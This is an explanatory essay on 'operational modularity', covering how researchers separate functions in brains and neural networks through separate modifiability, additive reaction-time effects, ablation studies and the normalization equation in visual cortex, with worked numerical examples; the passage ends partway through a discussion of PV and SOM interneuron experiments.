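# Operational modularity: studying the functions of brains and neural networks as if they were separate

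## What it means to study an operation separately

Researchers who study brains and artificial neural networks often examine one operation as though it ran separately from the rest of the system. Gain control in vision is a typical case. A physiologist records how often a neuron in an animal's visual cortex fires while a striped pattern on a screen grows in contrast. The firing rate rises with contrast, but it rises less steeply when the physiologist lays a second pattern over the first. The steepness of this rise is the neuron's gain, and gain control is the adjustment of that steepness. The physiologist can plot the firing rate against contrast, fit an equation to the curve and predict the response to a new pair of patterns without knowing what lowers the gain. It might be nearby inhibitory neurons, a change at the neuron's own inputs, or a stage of processing closer to the eye.

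"Operational modularity" is a convenient name for the assumption behind such work, that a researcher can study an operation as a separate unit whether or not a separate physical part performs it. The phrase has no settled definition in the literature, and the meaning of "module" is hardly more settled. Samuels's encyclopedia entry *Modularity* (2026) describes several different notions of a module within cognitive science alone. He traces some of the confusion to an old ambiguity about mental faculties, in which the "faculty of judgment" could mean either the ability to judge or the structures that give people that ability. Researchers who study artificial networks also lack an agreed definition. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) likens modularity to beauty in art, in that "everyone agrees that it's important, but nobody can say exactly what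 it means".

### Neurons, units and parts

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when those signals drive it hard enough, sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Physiologists usually summarize its activity as a firing rate, in spikes per second. Excitation makes a neuron more likely to fire, and inhibition makes it less likely. Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, feed back on one another. Neuron A excites neuron B, and B excites or inhibits A, either directly or through other cells. A change in A's activity therefore goes on to affect A again, and this feedback causes most of the difficulties with studying one piece at a time.

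The units of an artificial network are much simpler. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. A positive weight acts roughly like excitation and a negative weight like inhibition. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task. Designers usually arrange units in layers, each passing its activations to the next. In a recurrent network the units also feed back on one another, as cortical neurons do.

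The activations of a whole layer define a single point in a space with one axis for each unit. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of many units, and a subspace is a set of such directions. A subspace can carry information that no single unit carries alone, which makes it harder to say what counts as a "part". He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare the methods of neuroscience with those of research on artificial networks, list candidates in brains that range from components inside a cell to whole areas. Their candidates in artificial networks include units, layers, weights and attention heads (the components of a language model that move information from one word to another).

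### Three claims about a separate operation

Calling gain control "a separate operation" could mean that researchers can describe it separately, that they can change it separately, or that one physical part performs it. Each claim generally takes more evidence than the one before.

Describing an operation separately requires only saying what it does, not what performs it. He and colleagues illustrate this with a cash register, borrowing a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr. The register performs addition. It might do so by adding the rightmost digits first and carrying to the next column when they total ten or more. Both descriptions are true whether the machine contains gears or silicon, and neither would help anyone find the part that does the carrying. The physiologist's equation for gain control is a description of this sort. It can be exact and predict new data without showing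 what mechanism produces the gain control.

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, proposed separate modifiability as the general test for whether two processes are modules. Processes A and B are separately modifiable if each can change while the other stays the same. The evidence is a pair of experimental manipulations, F and G, where F changes A but not B, and G changes B but not A.

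*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) describes an experiment by Osman and colleagues that measured the times of two decisions separately. Six people watched for a letter or a digit on the left or the right. The side indicated which hand to use, and the category indicated whether to respond at all. Osman and colleagues targeted the choice of hand by making the mapping from side to hand awkward, and the decision whether to respond by making the letters and digits hard to tell apart. They derived a time for each decision from the voltage over the motor cortex. The awkward mapping lengthened the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds and the decision whether to respond by about 3. The confusable characters lengthened the decision whether to respond by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5.

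The two tiny effects matter as much as the two large ones, because the argument needs evidence that something stayed the same. A statistical test that fails to find an effect is not enough, since the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Sternberg calculates that the true effect behind the 2.5 milliseconds could be as large as 15 milliseconds. That is still far below 121 milliseconds, so the separation looks real, but "unchanged" here means changed by no more than 15 milliseconds.

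This result doesn't show where in the brain either decision takes place. The electrodes detected when the motor cortex began to favour one hand, but the choice that led to this could have happened anywhere upstream. The additive-factors method, which infers separate stages from reaction times, doesn't locate them either. As Sternberg puts it, people confuse processes with processors. Processes unfold in time, in an order that a flow chart can show, whereas processors are the parts of a machine, whose connections a circuit diagram can show.

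Localization is the claim that a particular physical part, or processor, performs the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out a strong version, in which the circuitry must be fairly limited in extent and serve only that function. The second condition is harder to meet, because an operation may well run in a small patch of tissue that also does several other jobs.

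Each claim can hold without the next. Osman's result is evidence for separate change with no evidence of location. For a description without separate change, imagine that the inhibitory neurons that set a cell's gain also set its resting firing rate. The physiologist can write one equation for the gain and another for the resting rate, yet every drug that acts on those neurons alters both. (In a real experiment this would be hard to establish, because a failed search for a more selective drug does not prove that none exists.)

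However, localization can hold without separate modifiability, so the three claims do not form a strict order. Sternberg gives the example of a process that supplies attention or motivation to other processes. A brain region might do nothing except supply this resource, and be active in exactly the tasks that need it, but a change in the supply would still change every process that depends on it. Finding a dedicated region therefore does not show that its operation can change without changing others.

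Operational modularity differs from the best-known sense of "module" in psychology. Fodor (1983) called a mental system modular if, roughly, it was specialized for one subject matter, innate, hardwired and autonomous "to some interesting extent". He thought perhaps the most important feature was informational encapsulation, meaning that the system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. None of the three claims above requires encapsulation or innateness. Two skills that someone learned last month could be separately modifiable, and gain control could have a simple equation without being a mental faculty.

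### Near-decomposability

Almost no part of a brain is completely independent of the others, so researchers who treat a part as independent need to ask how large an error they are making. The classic answer comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only in an aggregate way over a long one.

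Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly equal temperatures, though the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. During those days, one thermometer per room is enough, and nobody needs to know each cubicle's history.

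If we write the rates of heat flow between all pairs of cubicles as a matrix, with cubicles from the same room next to each other, the large numbers sit in square blocks along the diagonal and everything outside the blocks is zero or small. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems have this form but that natural systems often do. He also noted that in most physical systems the parts that interact strongly are close together, but nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances. Physical proximity is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a nervous system are nearly independent.

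A system of two parts is enough to show how much depends on the strength of the interaction. Let x1 and x2 be the activities of the parts, u1 and u2 the inputs they receive from outside, and c the strength with which each excites the other:

x1 = u1 + c·x2

x2 = u2 + c·x1

Set both outside inputs to 1. A researcher who disconnects part 1 and studies it alone finds an activity of 1. To find its activity in place, substitute the second equation into the first, which gives x1 = (u1 + c·u2) / (1 − c²). With both inputs at 1 this simplifies to 1 / (1 − c). If c is 0.1, part 1 has an activity of 1.11 in place, and the isolated measurement was about right. If c is 0.9, the activity in place is 10. In general the isolated measurement misses a fraction c of the true value, so the error is a tenth in the weakly coupled system and nine tenths in the strongly coupled one. (For c of 1 or more the activity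 grows without limit and never settles.)

The discrepancy takes time to build up. If both parts start at 1 and update simultaneously, then with c at 0.9, part 1 goes from 1 to 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and slowly approaches 10. With c at 0.1, it nearly reaches its limit after two steps. So even in a strongly coupled system, a measurement made before the first exchange would match the isolated value.

The same equations show how separate modifiability depends on c. If u1 rises from 1 to 2 while u2 stays the same and c is 0.1, part 1 rises by 1.01 and part 2 by only 0.10, which many experiments would report as no effect on part 2. If c is 0.9, the same change raises part 1 by 5.26 and part 2 by 4.74. At this value of c, changing either input changes both parts by almost the same amount, even though the parts are physically distinct and each has its own input.

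Even in the strongly coupled system, the sum and the difference of x1 and x2 are separately modifiable. Adding the two equations gives x1 + x2 = (u1 + u2) / (1 − c), and subtracting them gives x1 − x2 = (u1 − u2) / (1 + c). Raising both inputs by the same amount therefore changes only the sum, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes only the difference. This holds however strong the coupling is, provided c stays below 1. The sum and the difference are directions in the joint activity of both parts, so neither is located in part 1 or part 2 alone.

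Researchers who cannot measure interactions directly sometimes look at the wiring instead. A structural module is a group of parts more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the system, and anyone with a map of the connections can count those within and between groups. Experiments with artificial networks suggest that these counts are a weaker guide to function than one might hope. In *Dynamics of specialization*, whose experiments controlled how separate the halves of a simple network were, functional modularity appeared only at extreme levels of structural modularity. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* reports that when the rules on connections between modules were too strict, training could push a network to solve the whole task inside one module, so that its wiring looked modular but its function was not.

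How far real nervous systems can be decomposed is still disputed. *Getting over Atomism* defends a middle position, that a part's function can change with its context without preventing decomposition within each context.

### Selectivity, ablation and double dissociation

The oldest and easiest method is to record the activity of neurons or units and look for selectivity, the tendency to respond more to one kind of input or task than to others. Researchers compare conditions, such as pictures of faces and pictures of objects, and a part that responds more to faces becomes a candidate for the part that processes them. As He and colleagues point out, this is a correlation, and the part may have no causal role in the task. Feedback makes selectivity even harder to interpret. In the two-part system with c at 0.9, part 1 responds to a change in u2 nearly as strongly as to a change in u1, although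 only u1 reaches it directly.

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher removes, silences or replaces the activity of a part and observes what changes. In a brain, this means lesioning tissue or temporarily silencing cells; in an artificial network, it can be as simple as setting some activations to zero. Ablation shows that a part makes a difference, but the size of the difference is easy to misread. In the strongly coupled system, silencing part 2 reduces part 1's activity from 10 to 1, and silencing part 1 reduces part 2's activity by the same proportion. Each part could therefore be credited with nine tenths of the other's activity, so these results don't show how the two parts divide the work.

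Damage to a part may also impair function A and spare function B only because A is harder, so that any damage would affect it first. A double dissociation addresses this objection by adding the reverse result, in which damage to another part impairs B and spares A. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) call double dissociation the gold standard in neuroscience for establishing modularity, and they regard selectivity as a proxy for it.

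A double dissociation between two tasks does not show that either task divides into separately modifiable steps. Sternberg discusses an experiment by Merabet and colleagues in which people felt arrays of dots with their fingers and judged either how rough the arrays were or how far apart the dots were. Magnetic stimulation of the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, reduced people's sensitivity by 21 percent in the roughness task and by a negligible 5 percent in the distance task. Stimulation of the occipital cortex, which usually handles vision, reduced it by 16 percent in the distance task and 2 percent in the roughness task. This dissociates the two tasks, but each plausibly involves moving the fingers, forming an impression of the surface, extracting the relevant dimension and turning it into a number. The tasks could differ at any of these steps, so we cannot tell from this result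 which step depends on which region, or whether the steps can be modified separately. That would take a double dissociation of subprocesses within a single task, which Osman and colleagues looked for.

The outcome can also depend on what the experimenter removes. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on eleven tasks and concentrated on two that should have nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They scored each attempt at a double dissociation with an index that increases with selective damage and decreases with collateral damage. In networks whose units used tanh, a smooth, saturating function, removing the units most specialized for each task gave an index of 0.00. Removing subspaces found by an optimization procedure and tested on fresh data gave 0.47. An experimenter who ablated only single units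 would have concluded that these networks use the same machinery for both tasks, just as someone who looked only at x1 and x2 would miss their sum and difference.

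## Reaction-time experiments that separate stages without locating them

Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have used reaction times to divide the work between a signal and a person's response into steps. In 1868 Franciscus Donders timed people on two tasks, one of which he took to require an extra step, and subtracted the shorter time from the longer to get the duration of that step. This works only if the second task adds one step and doesn't change the others, which the two times alone cannot test. Saul Sternberg's additive-factors method, described in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), instead makes a single task harder in two different ways.

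### Why the effects should add

Suppose a task consists of two stages, a and b, and b starts only when a has finished. The experimenter varies two factors. F might be the clarity of the stimulus and G the familiarity of the response that goes with it. If F affects only the duration of a, and G affects only the duration of b, the total time is

T(F, G) = a(F) + b(G)

Let F1 and G1 be the easy versions and F2 and G2 the hard ones. Making both factors hard changes the time by

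T(F2, G2) − T(F1, G1) = [a(F2) − a(F1)] + [b(G2) − b(G1)]

The brackets contain the effect of F alone and the effect of G alone, so the joint effect is their sum. This holds for average times even when the durations vary from trial to trial and are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Responses might take 400 milliseconds when the stimulus is clear and the response is familiar. An unclear stimulus (factor F) might add 50 milliseconds, and an unfamiliar response (factor G) might add 80. If F and G affect separate stages, responses should take 530 milliseconds with both. If they take 570 instead, an unclear stimulus adds 50 milliseconds when the response is familiar but 90 when it is unfamiliar. Researchers usually conclude from such a result that F and G affect at least one stage in common.

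However, a result of 570 milliseconds counts against a set of assumptions, and we can't tell from it which one is wrong. Processes can be separately modifiable without being stages. For example, two processes might run side by side for 400 milliseconds each, and the response comes only when both have finished. If F lengthens one process to 450 milliseconds and G lengthens the other to 480, the response takes 480 milliseconds when both factors are hard. The effects don't add, even though each factor affects only its own process. The two decisions in Osman's experiment seem to have run in parallel like this.

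### Digits behind a checkerboard

An early experiment illustrates this reasoning, though some of its data don't quite fit. In *Two operations in character recognition* (1967), Sternberg asked twelve students to memorize a set of one, two or four digits. A test digit then appeared for 44 milliseconds, and the student pulled one lever if it belonged to the set and another if it did not. In half the conditions, a checkerboard pattern over the test digit made it harder to see.

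With clear digits in the first session, the average reaction time was close to 372 milliseconds plus 36 for every digit in the set. Sternberg proposed that people first encode the test digit and then compare it with each memorized digit in turn. On this account, the 36 milliseconds is the time for one comparison, and the 372 covers everything else, including encoding. If the checkerboard slows only encoding, it should add the same amount of time however many digits are in the set.

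In the first session, the delay caused by the checkerboard grew with the number of digits in memory, from about 75 milliseconds with one digit to 98 with four, as estimated from Sternberg's fitted lines. In the second session, about a week later, the delays were about 66 and 75 milliseconds. Sternberg concluded that encoding removes most of the degradation but, at least in unpractised people, leaves some, which slows each comparison too. He took this as evidence that people compare something like a cleaned-up image of the digit rather than its name, since a name would include nothing of the checkerboard.

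The second session is weaker evidence for additive effects than it looks. The checkerboard added 2.7 milliseconds per memorized digit, with a standard error of 3.8, so the true figure could be as high as about 12. That is more than the 7.6 that Sternberg measured in the first session and treated as real. Later researchers sometimes cite the result simply as a case of additive effects, as *Additive Effects of Item-Specific and Congruency Sequence Effects* does, although the checkerboard's effect grew with each digit in the first session and may have done so in the second.

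A later experiment by Sanders and colleagues, which Sternberg reanalysed, added a third factor and produced a cleaner pattern. Sixteen people responded aloud to digits made of dots. Extra dots degraded some of the digits. In some blocks people named the digit, and in others they followed an unfamiliar rule, answering "three" to a 2, "four" to a 3, and so on. They did this both after a normal night's sleep and after a night awake in the laboratory.

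The effects of degradation and the unfamiliar rule added almost perfectly, with an average deviation of 3.3 milliseconds from an additive fit. The effects of sleep loss and the unfamiliar rule also added, with an average deviation of 1.0 millisecond. But sleep loss slowed responses by 17 milliseconds when the digits were intact and by 98 when they were degraded. So sleep loss seems to slow the identification of the digit but not the choice of a response, though we might expect tiredness to slow both. However, people failed to respond on about 11 percent of trials, and degradation and the unfamiliar rule did seem to interact slightly in their effects on how often this happened.

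These times don't even show whether the two stages use different tissue. Sternberg gives the example of someone reading a smudged word. In the first stage, the reader forms an interpretation. In the second, the reader repeats the process on a new sample of letter features, guided by that interpretation. A flow chart of this would have two boxes, but a circuit diagram might have only one, with its output fed back to its input.

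### Rats, hunger and brain scans

Sternberg calls reaction time a composite measure because both processes contribute to it. To use such a measure, a researcher needs a rule for how the contributions combine, and for stages, they add. A pure measure reflects only one process, so it needs no such rule. Sternberg applies the test of separate modifiability to both kinds of measure, in animals as well as people, in his 2001 paper and in *Modular processes in mind and brain* (2011).

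Seth Roberts's work with rats provides a simple example of pure measures. The rats pressed a lever for food that became available a fixed time after a signal. On trials without food, their pressing rate peaked at about the usual feeding time. When Roberts moved the feeding time from 20 to 40 seconds, the peak came 20 seconds later, but its height changed by only about 1 press per minute. When he raised the share of trials with food from 0.2 to 0.8, the peak rose by 42 presses per minute and moved by about 1 second. This suggests that a rat's timing and its rate of pressing can each change without the other.

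Contributions can also multiply. In another experiment with rats, hours without food and frequency of reward each multiplied the rate of pressing by a roughly constant factor. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and an additive model accounted for 99.89 percent of the variance in the logarithms. The untransformed rates would fail a test for additivity, so an experimenter who assumed that contributions add would have missed the separation.

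Sternberg's brain-imaging example is an experiment by Pinel and colleagues, in which nine people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 65. The number was either near 65 or far from it, and appeared either in numerals or as a French number name ("68" or "soixante-huit"). Dehaene had already divided a similar task into stages of encoding, comparison and response, as the review *Timing the Brain* describes. The reaction times in Pinel's experiment also fitted separate encoding and comparison stages. People took 204 milliseconds longer to judge names than numerals, and 159 milliseconds longer to judge near numbers than far ones. The interaction between the two effects was only 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of 20.

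Pinel and colleagues also scanned the participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Sternberg averaged the effects over the regions they reported. In nine regions sensitive to notation, changing the notation altered the signal by 0.17 percent and changing the distance altered it by 0.06 percent. In seven regions sensitive to distance, notation altered the signal by 0.04 percent and distance by 0.32 percent. The factors that had additive effects on reaction time therefore had largely separate effects on the brain.

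The separation is less clear than these averages suggest. Pinel and colleagues seem to have selected the distance-sensitive regions partly because notation did not change the effect of distance there, so the selection itself produced some of the separation. Distance also had some effect in three of the nine notation-sensitive regions. Number names raised activity in some regions and lowered it in others, so numerals and names may depend on different groups of neurons. If so, "encoding" would be separately modifiable from comparison even though no single part of the brain carried it out.

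### Stages that overlap

James McClelland's 1979 cascade model challenges the inference from additive reaction times to separate stages. In a cascade, each process passes on partial results from the start instead of waiting until it finishes. *Reading Aloud* compares this to water running down a flight of stairs. Reaction times are often still close to additive even when processes overlap in this way.

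A small invented cascade shows why. Three processes form a chain, and the activation of each moves steadily towards the activation of the one before it. Their time constants, which set how quickly they catch up, are 50, 40 and 200 milliseconds. The person responds when the last process reaches 90 percent of its final level. Solving the equations for the chain gives these response times:

| First process | Second process | Response time (ms) |
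|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 563 |
| slowed to 80 | 40 | 606 |
| 50 | slowed to 70 | 604 |
| slowed to 80 | slowed to 70 | 646 |

Perfect additivity would give 647 in the last row, and no experiment on people could detect a difference of 1 millisecond. The slow third process dominates the time course, and slowing either of the faster ones mostly shifts it to the right. These shifts add up even though all three processes are active from the start.

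Sternberg accepts that models of this kind weaken the inference from additive effects to stages. But he replies that these models, like the invented cascade, produce additive effects because different factors affect separate processes, so additivity is still evidence that the processes are separately modifiable. Some researchers have since adopted this weaker reading. *The cognitive chronometric architecture of reading aloud*, for instance, treats additive effects as a sign of separable systems "even if they are cascaded".

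Stafford and Gurney (2011) supported the objection with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and are slower when the word names a different colour. In the experiment they discussed, colour saturation and agreement between word and colour had additive effects on reaction time. They showed that a model without discrete stages also produces additive effects. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, agreed that the additivity was persuasive and called it "consistent with" two successive stages. The model cannot refute a claim of consistency, but it adds a rival explanation, and additivity favours stages only to the extent that rival explanations predict it less well.

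Some rival models do predict additive effects less well. In many models of decision-making, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the most natural way for a factor to act is to change the rate of build-up. Suppose a response needs 1,000 units of evidence, which arrive at 2.5 units per millisecond, so the response takes 400 milliseconds. Suppose also that factor F slows the rate enough to raise the time to 450 milliseconds, and factor G slows it enough to raise the time to 480. If the two reductions in rate add, the response takes 554 milliseconds with both factors, rather than the 530 expected if their effects on time were additive. A model like this needs some further feature to produce additive times.

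### Measures that are not linear

The same calculation raises a more basic problem, since effects that add on one scale (evidence per millisecond) don't add on another (milliseconds). Henson's commentary on Sternberg, *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), centres on this problem. He points out that additive effects can occur without separate modules, even if separate modules always produce them. A single process could respond to one overall quantity, which we might call difficulty. If F adds 50 units of difficulty, G adds 80, and the process takes 1 millisecond per unit, the four times are 400, 450, 480 and 530, the same as for two stages.

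Interactions are no more decisive on Henson's account. A single process measured on a curved scale can produce effects that don't add, and if the process itself is nonlinear, it can even produce an effect that reverses direction. He assumes only that a measure is monotonic, meaning it always rises, or always falls, as the output of the process rises.

I think the objection is weaker for reaction time than for brain signals, because the durations of successive stages add in milliseconds, whereas nobody knows whether the fMRI signal is proportional to the work a process does.

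The sleep experiment's results are also hard to explain with a single process. Sleep loss interacted with degradation but not with the unfamiliar rule. If one process converted total difficulty into time, a linear relationship would produce no interactions, and a curved one should have made sleep loss interact with both factors.

Henson's solution is to use two or more measures. Suppose that across three conditions one brain region gives signals of 1, 2 and 3, while another gives 1, 3 and 2. Both signals rise from the first condition to the second, but from the second to the third one rises and the other falls. No single underlying quantity could produce both patterns if each signal is a monotonic function of it, even a nonlinear one. The selective effects that Pinel and colleagues found in different regions pass the same test, if the near-zero effects really are zero. Henson therefore agrees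 with Sternberg about the scans but disagrees about the reaction times.

Even this evidence does little to locate the processes when regions influence one another, because two regions could perform the same operation on inputs that earlier regions had already made different. If signals travel in only one direction, the pattern shows that distinct processes exist in the two regions or somewhere before them. If the regions feed back on one another, it shows only that distinct processes exist somewhere in the network.

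Additive reaction times alone support the claim that two factors affect different processes, if the processes' contributions to the total time sum and a single process responding to total difficulty is implausible. They are weaker evidence that one process finishes before the next begins, and no evidence of where the processes take place.

Evidence about order has to come from a measurement taken partway through the reaction. Smulders and colleagues recorded when the motor cortex began to favour one hand, which split each reaction time into two intervals. Degrading the stimulus lengthened the earlier interval by 34 milliseconds and the later one by 1. Requiring three keystrokes instead of one lengthened the earlier interval by 4 milliseconds and the later one by 21. In the invented cascade, slowing the first process delays the response by 43 milliseconds, but only 14 milliseconds of that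 delay have built up when the last process reaches 10 percent of its final level. If that level corresponds to the first sign of a favoured hand, about two thirds of the delay should fall in the later interval, which would be about 23 milliseconds of a 34-millisecond effect. The measured effect on the later interval was 1 millisecond with a standard error of 8, which is compatible with about 18 at most. The result counts against this cascade, though one with a faster final process might still fit.

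## Gain control, one equation computed by several circuits

Like psychologists who time people's responses, physiologists who record from neurons find it hard to say which part of the brain performs an operation, even though they work much closer to those parts. Gain control is an example. Visual neuroscientists have had an equation for it since the early 1990s, and that equation fits data from flies and monkeys. They agree much less about which circuits and cells produce the behaviour it describes.

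### The normalization equation

Normalization means dividing a neuron's response by a term that includes the summed activity of a pool of neurons. In its simplest form,

R = D^n / (σ^n + sum of D^n over the pool)

D is the neuron's drive, the input it gets from the stimulus before any suppression. R is its response as a fraction of the maximum. The pool contains the neuron itself and many others, most of which prefer different stimuli. The exponent n exaggerates the difference between strong and weak drives. It averages about 2 in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. The constant σ is the drive at which a neuron reaches half its maximum response when no other neuron in its pool is active.

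With n = 2 and σ = 10, a neuron with a drive of 20 and an otherwise silent pool responds at 400 / (100 + 400), or 0.80 of its maximum. If a second stimulus gives another neuron in the pool an equal drive, the denominator rises to 900 and the first neuron's response falls to 0.44, though its own drive hasn't changed. It would now need a drive of about 45 to get back to 0.80. But if the first neuron's drive is 200, the same second stimulus lowers its response by only 1 percent. So activity in the rest of the pool raises the drive that the neuron needs to reach any given level, here by a factor of 2.2, rather than dividing every response by the same factor.

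### Masks, odours and attention

Matteo Carandini and David Heeger argued in 2012 that normalization is a canonical neural computation, meaning one that the brain repeats in many places and applies to different problems. Their evidence began with V1, in experiments that overlay two striped patterns, or gratings. The test grating has the neuron's preferred orientation, and the mask is perpendicular to it. The mask evokes no response alone, but it lowers the response to the test. In the equation, the mask adds to the pool without adding to the neuron's drive.

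The equation also explains why a V1 neuron's response levels off as contrast rises. On the normalization account, the pooled activity that divides the response grows with contrast, whatever the grating's orientation. A maximum firing rate can't be the cause, because the response levels off at about the same contrast for the best orientation as for a poor one, which evokes far fewer spikes.

More surprisingly, the equation predicts that a mask that weakly excites the neuron when shown alone should suppress its response to a better stimulus. Suppose n is 1, σ is 10, and two gratings each have a contrast of 50. The neuron takes its full drive from the first grating but only a fifth as much from the second. The second grating alone gives a response of 10/60, or 0.17. The first alone gives 50/60, or 0.83, and adding the second lowers this to 60/110, or 0.55. V1 neurons show both effects.

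In 2010, Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson found a similar pattern in the fruit fly's antennal lobe, which receives signals from odour receptors. They plotted a neuron's response to a test odour against the activity of the receptor neurons that feed it. Adding a mask odour that did not drive the neuron shifted this curve to the right, meaning the neuron needed more input to respond as strongly. The normalization equation fitted the curves for every mask concentration when only the mask term could vary.

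Experiments on attention produced results that seemed to conflict. In some, attending to a stimulus made visual neurons respond as if its contrast were higher, which changed their responses to faint stimuli a lot and to strong ones hardly at all. In others, attention multiplied the response at every contrast. Reynolds and Heeger (2009) proposed that attention multiplies the drive before normalization, and that the size of the stimulus and the spread of attention determine which effect appears.

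To see why, suppose again that n is 1 and σ is 10, and that attention doubles the drive. If the stimulus is small and attention is broad, both the numerator and the pool double. The response to a contrast of 5 rises from 5/15 to 10/20, an increase of half, while the response to a contrast of 90 rises from 90/100 to 180/190, an increase of about 5 percent. If the stimulus is large and attention is narrow, most of the pool lies outside the attended region, so attention doubles the numerator but hardly changes the denominator, and the response nearly doubles at every contrast. A later behavioural experiment varied the sizes of both the stimulus and the attended region and confirmed these predictions.

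I find the attention result more persuasive than most of the curve fits. The general form of the equation has a weight for every input, several exponents and a baseline, so it can fit many curves. Predicting which of two patterns will appear under which conditions is much harder.

### The same equation with different circuits

In the fly, a drug that blocks GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter, greatly reduces the effect of the mask odour. Normalization there seems to depend on inhibitory connections onto the incoming nerve endings. In V1, blocking GABA-A receptors, which carry much of the brain's fast inhibition, had no effect on the suppression caused by a mask grating or on the levelling off of responses as contrast increases. The same equation describes both systems, so nobody could have used it to predict that the blockers would weaken normalization in the fly but not in V1. Reynolds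 and Heeger's model of attention specifies where the multiplication enters the calculation but not which cells carry it out.

*Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization* lists several alternatives that neuroscientists have proposed: inhibition within the cortex, tiring synapses from the thalamus (the relay between the eyes and the cortex), inhibition of incoming nerve endings, and circuits that amplify weak inputs more than strong ones. Tiring synapses could explain why a mask grating weakens the response to a test grating in V1. If both gratings use the same synapses, the mask tires them, and they transmit less of the test's signal. But this can't explain surround suppression, in which a pattern outside the region that drives a neuron lowers its response, because the surrounding pattern uses different synapses.

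A proposed mechanism often has effects that the equation doesn't describe. One form of inhibition opens channels in the neuron's membrane, so that current leaks out. The change in voltage equals the input current divided by the membrane's conductance, so doubling the conductance halves the response. It also halves the time the membrane takes to respond, so responses should become briefer as well as smaller. Recordings from the thalamus show both changes as contrast rises. In V1 the evidence is mixed. Conductance rises with contrast, but it also depends on orientation, which it shouldn't if it reflected only a pool of neurons that responds to all orientations.

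Even within V1, the equation's single denominator seems to combine signals from different circuits. Suppression by an overlapping mask begins almost immediately and depends little on orientation, whereas suppression by the surround begins later and does depend on orientation. Prolonged viewing weakens surround suppression but not mask suppression. This meets half of Sternberg's test of separate modifiability, which also requires a manipulation that changes mask suppression without changing surround suppression.

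Steady responses alone can't even reveal whether a circuit uses feedback. Suppose two neurons each have a drive of 20, with n = 2 and σ = 10 again. In a feedforward circuit the pool signal comes from the drives, and each neuron responds at 400/900, or 0.44. In a feedback circuit it comes from the responses. One such circuit multiplies each neuron's D²/σ², which is 4, by whatever remains of 1 after subtracting both responses:

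R1 = 4 × (1 − R1 − R2)

R2 = 4 × (1 − R1 − R2)

Solving these gives 0.44 for each neuron again, and the two circuits also give the same responses for any other pair of drives. If an experimenter stops neuron 2 from firing but leaves its input intact, neuron 1 stays at 0.44 in the feedforward circuit, because neuron 2's drive is still included in the pool. In the feedback circuit, R2 becomes zero and neuron 1 rises to 0.80.

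So the equation can explain why a mask suppresses a response it cannot evoke, and can predict responses to new combinations of stimuli. But it has no term for a class of cells, so it can't predict what will happen when someone silences one.

Recent circuit models address this gap by adding cell types. *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* describes a recurrent model with one type of principal excitatory neuron and three types that modulate it, in which local inhibitory neurons produce normalization in each visual area. Such a model shows that local inhibition could produce normalization, but does not show that the cortex works this way. *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* mainly considers side-by-side stimuli and notes that other arrangements may involve different circuit mechanisms, although overlapping stimuli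 gave similar results in its model.

### Which cells divide and which subtract

Optogenetics, the use of light to control neurons, gave experimenters a more direct way to study cell types. They take mice with a genetic marker in one class of neuron and inject a virus that gives only those cells a light-sensitive channel. Blue light then makes the cells fire. From 2012 on, several laboratories used this method in mouse V1 on two classes of interneuron (here, inhibitory neurons with local connections). Parvalbumin (PV) neurons mostly contact the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, while somatostatin (SOM) neurons mostly contact the dendrites, the branches that receive input.

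The laboratories wanted to know which class divides responses and which subtracts from them. Suppose a neuron fires 40 spikes per second to its best orientation, 20 to an intermediate one and 10 to its worst. Dividing by two gives 20, 10 and 5, which halves the gain but leaves the neuron as selective as before. Subtracting 10 gives 30, 10 and 0, which makes the neuron more selective. This division is simpler than normalization because the factor is the same for every response.

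Nathan Wilson and colleagues, working with Mriganka Sur at MIT, activated each class while imaging the responses of many neurons. They concluded that PV neurons mainly divide those responses, which preserves selectivity, and that SOM neurons mainly subtract from them, which sharpens it. In *Parvalbumin-Expressing Interneurons Linearly Transform Cortical Responses to Visual Stimuli* (2012), Atallah, Bruns and colleagues raised and lowered the activity of PV neurons. This changed responses in the upper layers of V1 a great deal but their tuning only modestly. They described the change as a multiplication plus a shift, with a threshold below which the neuron doesn't fire.

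Lee, Kwan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year, in *Activation of Specific Interneurons Improves V1 Feature Selectivity and Visual Perception*. They recorded from all layers of V1 while gratings drifted in 24 directions, in alternating blocks with and without the laser. Activating PV neurons narrowed the tuning of other neurons. Activating SOM neurons suppressed firing in even more cells, 71 out of 91, but did not significantly change tuning. The difference remained when the team compared neurons whose firing had fallen by similar amounts, so stronger suppression by one class does not fully explain it.

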